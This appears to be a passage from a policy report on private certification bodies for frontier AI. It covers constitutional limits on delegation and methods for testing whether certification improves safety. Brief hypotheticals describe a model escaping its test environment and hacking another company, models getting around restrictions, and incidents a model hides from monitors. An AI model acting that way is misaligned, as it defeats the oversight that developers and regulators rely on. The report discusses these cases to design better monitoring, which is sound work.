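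In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that such appeals come too late. He compared the system to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, which the police review afterwards. In his view, the enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the speed limit. Many people also settle before an appeal, so the agency may never review what the private investigators did. The court declared the enforcement provisions void in June 2026.

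The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could overturn any penalty and could write rules requiring the Authority to ask permission before acting. The challengers had also attacked the law as a whole rather than a particular penalty, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally.

The government's lawyers defend the law in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) with the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and decides that the jockey broke the rule. The FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The argument is weaker for searches, because the FTC can't undo a search. A rule the FTC approved in December 2025 requires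 the Authority to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena or suing. According to the brief, the Authority has never done either.

The government and the Authority asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and their petitions were still pending in September. Anyone drafting an AI law should plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter view, because a developer with offices in Texas could challenge the law there.

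### Expelling a broker

FINRA wanted to use an expedited process to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and a brokerage that can't trade may go out of business before it can win an appeal. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington concluded, in a preliminary ruling, that expulsion without prior SEC review was probably unconstitutional. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

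An AI developer could survive a delay more easily than a brokerage could, but a three-month delay might still mean losing billions of dollars and its lead over competitors. A court would probably treat a private order blocking a major model as at least as serious as Alpine's expulsion.

### A working test for an AI law

These cases support allowing a private body to propose and assist, as long as a government agency has real power to review and change its decisions and makes the final decision. The safest law requires the agency to decide on penalties and other coercive steps before they take effect.

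| Step | What the private body does | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| A new test or safety limit | Drafts it | Approves, rejects or rewrites it |
| A developer withholds documents | Reports the refusal | Orders the developer to hand them over |
| A model fails | Publishes its finding and recommends a ban | Decides whether to ban the model |
| A developer breaks a rule | Gathers evidence and suggests a fine | Imposes the fine or goes to court |

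The statute itself should require these steps. If only the agency's rules required them, a later administration could remove them, and a court might strike down the law for allowing their removal.

Thomas's blueprint for an AI version of FINRA would pass the test in the first row, because the supervising agency approves every rule and can write its own. But Thomas would let the private body impose lighter sanctions itself, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, and the sanctioned company could appeal to the agency afterwards. The Fifth Circuit rejected much the same sequence for horse racing. Thomas also wants to limit the agency's power to edit rules, so that politicians can't take over the drafting. Limits on subject matter might survive, but a limit that stopped the agency from changing rules because it disagreed with the body's policy choices would recreate the horseshoe problem.

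Due process also limits who can take part in a decision. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim that horse racing's private regulators had a financial interest in controlling their competitors. An AI body would be harder to defend against such a claim if an executive from a rival developer helped decide whether Larkspur could release its model, since the rival could win Larkspur's customers during any delay. Industry governors could comment on general standards, but the law should exclude them from decisions about particular developers. Larkspur should also be able to see and answer the evidence against it before the agency decides.

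### Three AI designs under the test

**A body whose refusal blocks release** is the design most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. If the law bans every model without a certificate, and only a private body can issue certificates, the body's refusal has the same effect as a government order. Allowing appeals to the agency might not make the law constitutional, because Larkspur would have to keep its model off the market during the appeal.

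The remedy is to make the agency responsible for the refusal. Suppose the certification body finishes its 14-week assessment and recommends a ban. The agency could have ten working days to adopt the recommendation, change it or approve the model, and would have to give reasons. Because a ban would be the agency's own decision, it could stay in force while Larkspur appealed in court. If the certification body found an urgent danger before finishing its assessment, the agency could issue a temporary order the same day.

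**A private body whose report informs an agency's decision** faces much less constitutional risk, because the report changes nobody's legal position until an official acts on it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way, because the Secretary of Commerce, not the IVO that reported a danger, would decide whether to suspend the model.

Access is the part of the scheme most open to constitutional challenge. The Fifth Circuit counted investigations, searches and subpoenas as government powers, even if no penalty follows. An assessor that could enter Larkspur's data centre without its consent would therefore raise the same problem as one that could fine Larkspur. Congress can instead require Larkspur to admit assessors and let the agency punish a refusal, which the assessor would record and report.

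**Competing licensed verifiers.** Fathom's voluntary marketplace raises few problems under the doctrine, since a developer can ignore it. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory regulatory markets raise more, because private regulators would write binding requirements. The government could revoke a bad regulator's licence, but the Fifth Circuit looked for power over each decision, not just over the organisation. The government would therefore need to approve each regulator's requirements and be able to change them.

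Supporters could argue that no single private body controls a developer's future, because the developer can always switch to another verifier. Being able to switch makes abuse less likely, but all the verifiers might refuse the same model. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by having IVOs judge developers against standards in the law and leaving penalties to the government.

The private nondelegation doctrine concerns federal power, so it would not apply directly to the Illinois audit law or California's bills. States must still respect due process, and their own constitutions can also limit delegation.

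### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for the supervisor

If an agency must make the final decision, it matters who can fire its leaders. Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal so that presidents could not dictate their decisions. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without the cause the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 in his favour and overruled the 1935 case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", which belongs to the president, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

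The ruling probably also covers other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding regulations and decide cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The SEC does all three, so putting an AI regulator under it, as Bessent's plan reportedly would, no longer gives the regulator much legal protection from the White House. Thomas concludes that Congress should choose the supervisor for its expertise.

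There may also be a reason to avoid the older commissions. Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, raises the possibility that agencies Congress meant to be independent are now illegal altogether. Courts may well reject such a drastic result, but a law that put the Commerce Department in charge would not face this risk, since presidents have always been able to dismiss the Secretary of Commerce.

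Thomas sees the private body's board, which the president can't dismiss, as the main remaining source of independence. But if the board found Larkspur's model too dangerous, the president could tell the supervising agency to approve it anyway, and could replace an agency head who refused. The board could still publish its finding, so the public would know that the government had overruled the experts. The law should therefore let the body publish without the agency's permission and make the agency explain every disagreement in writing.

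The board stays independent only as long as courts consider it private, and Congress can't settle that by calling it private. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it to pursue government goals and had kept the power to appoint most of its directors. In 2010 the Court also treated the accounting regulator PCAOB, whose board the SEC appoints, as part of the government. That ruling removed the board members' special protection against dismissal, and the SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chair in 2021.

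In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's power to appoint the non-profit's board helped to show that the non-profit was properly supervised, but in the Amtrak case, the government's power to appoint directors helped to show that the company was not private at all. An AI law should therefore rely for supervision mainly on the agency's power over rules and decisions, and leave most appointments to people outside government. A veto over candidates, as Thomas proposes, is less risky than a power to choose them.

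Congress has another option if it only wants independent information. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports that Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work. An office like the Government Accountability Office could examine AI developers for Congress and publish its findings. The office could not fine developers or stop a model, and legislators could cut its budget.

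### Can close supervision make a private regulator lawful?

Some lawyers think that no amount of supervision would be enough. Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint the officials who exercise significant federal power, though Congress may let the president, department heads or courts appoint less senior ones without Senate consent. FINRA enforces federal law, but none of its staff were appointed in either of these ways.

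Morgan also complains that people FINRA investigates do not get the full protection of the Bill of Rights. For instance, FINRA can ban a broker for refusing to answer its questions, even if the broker fears the answers could lead to criminal charges. An AI engineer could face the same choice if an AI regulator had this power.

*Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry 2026, Cato Institute) likewise argues that the directors of such bodies should be appointed the way federal officers are. If the Supreme Court agreed, the government would have to choose the board of a FINRA for AI, and the president could probably dismiss its members. But this is not the law now. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument in the horse-racing case because, under the test from the Amtrak case, the Authority was not part of the government.

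The usual reply is that close supervision solves the problem. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, writing in the Washington Examiner, calls this "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". Under his proposal, a private body tests models and recommends action, while a federal supervisor can rewrite binding rules and reviews serious sanctions before they take effect. Membership would be voluntary at first. If Congress later made it compulsory, the system would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. His proposal fits the case law better than Morgan's position does.

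An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in response that the safeguards needed to make a private regulator constitutional would defeat its purpose. Congress would create the regulator to avoid the delays of government, but would then have to add approvals, hearings and appeals until it worked like an agency. The essay cites the history of American stock exchanges. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to govern themselves, with the government ready to intervene if necessary. After self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges in 1975.

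This history is a fair warning, but approvals would be a much smaller burden for frontier AI. The horse-racing Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, and approving each one in advance would be a lot of work. If developers release 15 major models a year, the agency would approve only 15 release decisions and an occasional fine. The private body would still hire its own engineers, pay them market salaries and develop its own tests, which are the main reasons for creating it.

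The Cato essay proposes splitting the work among several private evaluators, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its field. The government's cybersecurity agency might supervise the evaluator for hacking, and the health department might supervise the one for biological weapons. CAISI would set minimum requirements for all the evaluators, and the government would still decide whether to punish a developer or block a model.

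Keeping coercive powers with the government makes sense under any design. Splitting the evaluators by field is less attractive because some dangers span several fields. If Larkspur's model escaped its test environment and hacked another company, the agencies might first have to decide which of them should handle it. Several small evaluators would also compete for the same few experts.

### A body that only examines and reports

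Most of these objections are much weaker if the private body has no power over developers. The Appointments Clause covers people who exercise significant authority under federal law, and writing a critical report about Larkspur does not normally require such authority. The Cato essay accepts that nonbinding evaluations raise different constitutional questions from fines and bans. Slaughter's case does not obviously threaten such a body either. Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), though his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve.

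A drafter can still turn an assessor's report into an order by accident. If the law required Larkspur to withdraw its model whenever an assessor reported a "serious" weakness, or to follow every recommendation, the assessor would in practice be issuing the orders. The agency should have to read the report and decide what to order, even if it nearly always agrees with the assessor.

A report can also do great damage without any legal effect, for instance if hospitals and banks stop buying the model after reading it. The customers make that choice themselves, so it does not involve governmental power. Larkspur's best protection against a careless report is its chance to correct the draft.

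### Binding certificates in Europe

European law more readily gives private decisions direct legal effect. A notified body such as TÜV Rheinland can keep a pacemaker off the European market by refusing a certificate, and no government official has to approve the refusal. The manufacturer can appeal or apply to a different notified body. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems but does not require certification for frontier models.

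The European Court of Justice also limited delegation in *Meroni* (1958), a case about scrap metal subsidies. It ruled that European authorities could give outside bodies only clearly defined tasks under close supervision, not broad discretion over policy. Notified bodies fit more easily within such limits because they check products against requirements that legislators have already set. An American law could copy the European system's standards and inspections, but to be safe it should also require an official to sign each refusal.

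## Testing whether certification makes anyone safer

A certification body could have honest assessors, a clear standard and a sound legal basis, and still make no difference to how many people AI harms. The number of certificates it issues doesn't measure its effect on safety, because a worthless scheme can issue as many as a strict one. Four methods are better: hiding known faults for assessors to find, repeating some of their work, comparing certified companies with uncertified ones, and keeping records of incidents.

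### A shop with 35 planted faults

Online shops that take card payments have to pass regular automatic security scans under the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. A scanning company sends thousands of requests to the shop's website to look for weaknesses, and issues a certificate if it finds none that the shop must fix. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scanners by building a shop and planting 35 faults in it.

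A scanner could detect 29 of the faults from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six commercial services, repaired only what each service required, and then had the shop scanned again.

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious faults. The best found 21 of the 29 faults and left seven in place. The worst found seven, required three repairs, and certified the shop with at least 25 faults left. Price was a poor guide to quality. A service that cost $2,995 a year found 17 faults, and one that cost $250 found 16.

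Some of the failures were in enforcing fixes for problems the services had already detected. All six services noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, but only two made the researchers fix it. An experiment that recorded only what the scanners found would have missed these failures.

Four of the six services were on the card industry's approved list. To get on it, a company has to pass a supervised test on a website much like the researchers' shop. The companies knew they were taking that test, but they had no reason to suspect that the shop was also a test. An AI certification body should therefore keep testing its assessors after it approves them, without telling them when.

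The body could plant faults to test an assessor, with the help of one senior manager at a developer. The manager would add three unapproved accounts to the access list for the model weights, and the body would check whether the assessor asked about them. The accounts would open only a dummy file, so they would create no real risk. Some cases should contain no planted faults, because otherwise an assessor who failed everybody would get a perfect score. One of the card scanners reported a fault that did not exist, apparently because the shop let customers choose their currency.

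Planted faults can show only whether assessors find the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, which excludes any form of deception that no one has seen yet. The results also need to be published. Some scanning companies' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so Rahaman and colleagues had to leave out the companies' names. An AI certification body should refuse to approve any assessor with such terms.

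The researchers also ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 1,031 (86 per cent) had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification. The most common, on 760 sites, was running other companies' code without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. More alarmingly, 169 sites let customers send sensitive information without encryption.

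The researchers assumed that these sites had passed their scans, since banks require it, but did not see the certificates. They also had no uncertified sites for comparison, a weakness their study shares with the research on vulnerabilities in certified security products. The sites might have been even less secure without the scans.

### How many assessments to repeat

Back-checks by a second team, like those that exposed the false pollution readings in Gujarat, can catch mistakes that nobody planted. If a share f of an assessor's passes are false, and the second team always notices, the chance that n back-checks will catch at least one is

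1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 per cent of passes are false (f = 10 per cent), 22 back-checks have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the second team notices only four out of five false passes it checks, that chance falls to 84 per cent, and it takes 28 back-checks to reach 90 per cent again.

Twenty-two repeat assessments is a lot for frontier AI. If developers release 15 major models a year, a body that repeated every assessment would need about a year and a half to complete 22, and one that repeated a quarter of them would need almost six years. Even if none of the 22 revealed a false pass, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were higher than that, 22 repeat assessments would reveal no false passes less than 5 per cent of the time.

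The body can learn faster by repeating parts of assessments. If each assessment contained 40 separate findings, such as "every account has an approval" or "the alarms stayed on for six months", 15 assessments a year would produce 600 findings. If a second team repeated the work behind 60 of them and found no errors, the body could be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the 600 were wrong. It should choose the 60 from all 15 assessments, because a careless assessor probably makes several mistakes in the same assessment.

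### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows why someone also has to check a scheme's enforcers. Since July 2023, employers that use software to choose between job candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If the software selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing it, though the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws.

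Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, which found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. An employer that gets a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't, so published audits may show less bias than unpublished ones.

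The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of its work. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists the problems he found, including poor handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department agreed to most of his recommendations.

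Without the Comptroller's review, one violation among 32 companies would have looked like excellent compliance. If an AI certification body reports few violations, that count should be doubted too until an outsider has also looked for violations. But the review doesn't show whether the law made hiring fairer. To find out, researchers would need to compare whom employers hired before and after the law, and do the same for similar employers outside New York.

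### Why certified firms make fewer insurance claims

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is one of the few with figures for both certified and uncertified organisations. It covers five basic kinds of protection against common attacks. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, which a certification body checks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

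The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the British technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned from a consultancy, cites a comparison in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92 per cent on the day the evaluation came out and offered it as proof that the scheme works.

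A lower rate of insurance claims among certified firms doesn't prove that certification makes them safer, because careful firms are probably more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 9 per cent chance. Only careful firms get certified, and the uncertified firms are half careful and half careless. The claim rate would then be 1 per cent for certified firms and 5 per cent for uncertified firms. The certified firms' rate would be 80 per cent lower even if certification had no effect.

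There are signs of this kind of self-selection. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that could have had one. The evaluation surveyed 606 organisations that were or had been certified and 516 that never had been. The first group rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the second at 3.7. The certified organisations also thought they would very likely have adopted the same protections without the scheme. DSIT acknowledges that they may already have been more inclined towards security.

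The insurance could distort the comparison. Certified British organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get a policy worth up to £25,000 with their certificate, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. If the claims data include such policies, some certified firms may not have claimed after an attack because they forgot they were insured. A firm that bought its own policy is more likely to remember it.

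Cyber Essentials may still work very well. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's protections dealt with 99 per cent of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested. This is good evidence that the protections help organisations that use them, but nobody knows how many organisations use them only because of the certificate.

One way to test whether certification makes organisations safer would be to study those that had little choice about getting it. In the survey, 35 per cent said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Researchers could compare their claims before and after the requirement with those of similar firms that had no such contracts. Organisations' opinions of their own security are much less useful, because certified and uncertified organisations were both very confident.

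Such comparisons won't work for frontier developers because there are too few of them, and a law requiring them all to get certified would leave no uncertified developers for comparison. The method could work for the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models. A government could take 2,000 of these companies and offer free certification to a randomly chosen half. If 10 per cent of companies normally had a serious incident each year and certification halved that risk, researchers would expect about 50 incidents a year in the group offered certification and 100 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The gap would be smaller if many companies turned down the offer.

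### What auditors concluded about the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met duties such as dealing with illegal content, protecting children, and assessing the risks its service poses to society. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits.

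| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative opinion overall | 84 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11 per cent | 6 per cent |

In 2024, every audited service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The auditors criticised paying clients too often to have been simply selling approval. In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive report.

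KPMG, one of the auditors, calls the change a steady improvement. But the last three rows leave out every duty on which the auditors gave no opinion, and those were often the most important ones. In 2024, auditors declined to judge how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled risks to society. The European Commission was already investigating these companies, and the auditors argued that it might have evidence they had not seen. For Facebook, they declined to judge 14 provisions.

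Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for auditors not judging duties that the European Commission is investigating, and points out that an audit matters most where a regulator suspects a violation. One auditor, FTI Consulting, did judge the platform X on duties under investigation, and gave negative opinions on some of them.

X replaced FTI with a different auditor, BDO, for 2025. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that BDO gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. Negative opinions on X's compliance with those duties therefore disappeared from the statistics, although X had rejected FTI's recommendations. An AI certification body that published only its pass rate could likewise report progress when safety had not improved.

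The opinions that auditors did give are hard to compare, because a company could get a worse result when its auditors were more open about what they did not know. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked evidence on whether users' settings had properly changed the app's recommendations throughout the year, and their conclusion was negative. YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion and wrote that they had confirmed the site could tell children from adults, but gave no method or error rate.

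The auditors also let companies define important terms. Facebook has to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which it defined as 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which Facebook's auditors called one of its definitions inadequate. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform does. For example, an account that behaves like a 14-year-old's could reveal whether the platform uses a child's interests to choose advertisements, regardless of what the company claims in its documents.

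The third round of reports under the Digital Services Act was still coming out in early December 2026. FTI, which audits Pornhub, found for the second year in a row that the site fails to protect minors, and Pornhub again refused to check all its users' ages. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe.

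On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), these advertisements had appeared on users' screens billions of times, and the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, the auditors' refusals in 2024 covered one of the worst problems on the two platforms.

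OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor too, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a body certifies six developers and none of them causes a catastrophe for five years. If each developer had a yearly risk p, the chance of such a record over these 30 developer-years would be (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 9.5 per cent. The clean record is therefore still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk of nearly 10 per cent for each developer. At that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the six developers would be 45 per cent every year.

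| Yearly risk per developer to rule out | Years without a catastrophe, with six developers |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 |
| 1 per cent | 50 |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 |

Even these figures are too optimistic. They assume that the risk never changes and that the developers' failures are unrelated. But each new model may be more dangerous than the last, and developers who use similar methods may all make the same mistake.

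Smaller incidents, such as a model getting around a restriction without hurting anyone, happen often enough to be counted. But a developer that improves its monitoring will notice more of them, so a rising count can be a good sign. A developer can also keep its count low by not looking for incidents.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by checking how many from one catch turn up in a second, and the same method could work for incidents. Suppose Larkspur's monitors catch 40 incidents in a year. The assessor searches the same records without seeing Larkspur's list and finds 30, including 20 that are on the list. Larkspur caught two thirds of the assessor's incidents, so it probably caught about two thirds of all incidents, which puts the total near 60. Together they found 50, so both missed about ten. The true number may be higher, because an incident that a model hid well from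 Larkspur was probably also hard for the assessor to find.

### What a body with six clients should publish

The best direct evidence that certification changed something is an assessor's measurement of the same hazard before and after. Suppose a thief could have taken 360 gigabytes of Larkspur's weights at the first assessment and 72 gigabytes at the second (both figures are invented). Theft would have become harder, and the first refusal to certify would be the likely reason. The certification body should publish such measurements once the weakness no longer exists. Several other indicators produce useful numbers within a year or two.

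| Indicator | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that assessors found | 17 of 20, with one false alarm in ten clean cases | The faults were too easy |
| Errors in repeated findings | 2 of 60 | Both teams made the same mistake |
| Serious faults that developers fixed | 27 of 31, half of them within 40 days | Assessors overlooked the faults that were hardest to fix |
| Who first noticed each incident | Developer 40, assessor 10, outsiders 3 | Nobody noticed some incidents |
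| Questions that assessors could not answer | 5 of 90 | Assessors gave answers without enough evidence |
| Refused certificates and changes of assessor | 2 refusals, 1 change | Weak applicants withdrew before the decision |

The body should publish the counts as well as any percentages, since "10 per cent of assessments" might mean one assessment out of ten. It should also list results for each assessor by name, much as the American accounting regulator PCAOB reports on individual audit firms. Somebody outside the body should plant the faults and choose which findings to repeat, because the body's own staff would prefer good results.

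The certification body also has to decide in advance how it will respond to bad results. For instance, an assessor that misses more than a quarter of the planted faults could lose the right to take new clients until it passes another unannounced test. If most assessors miss the same fault, the body should change its methods and re-examine the certificates that relied on them.
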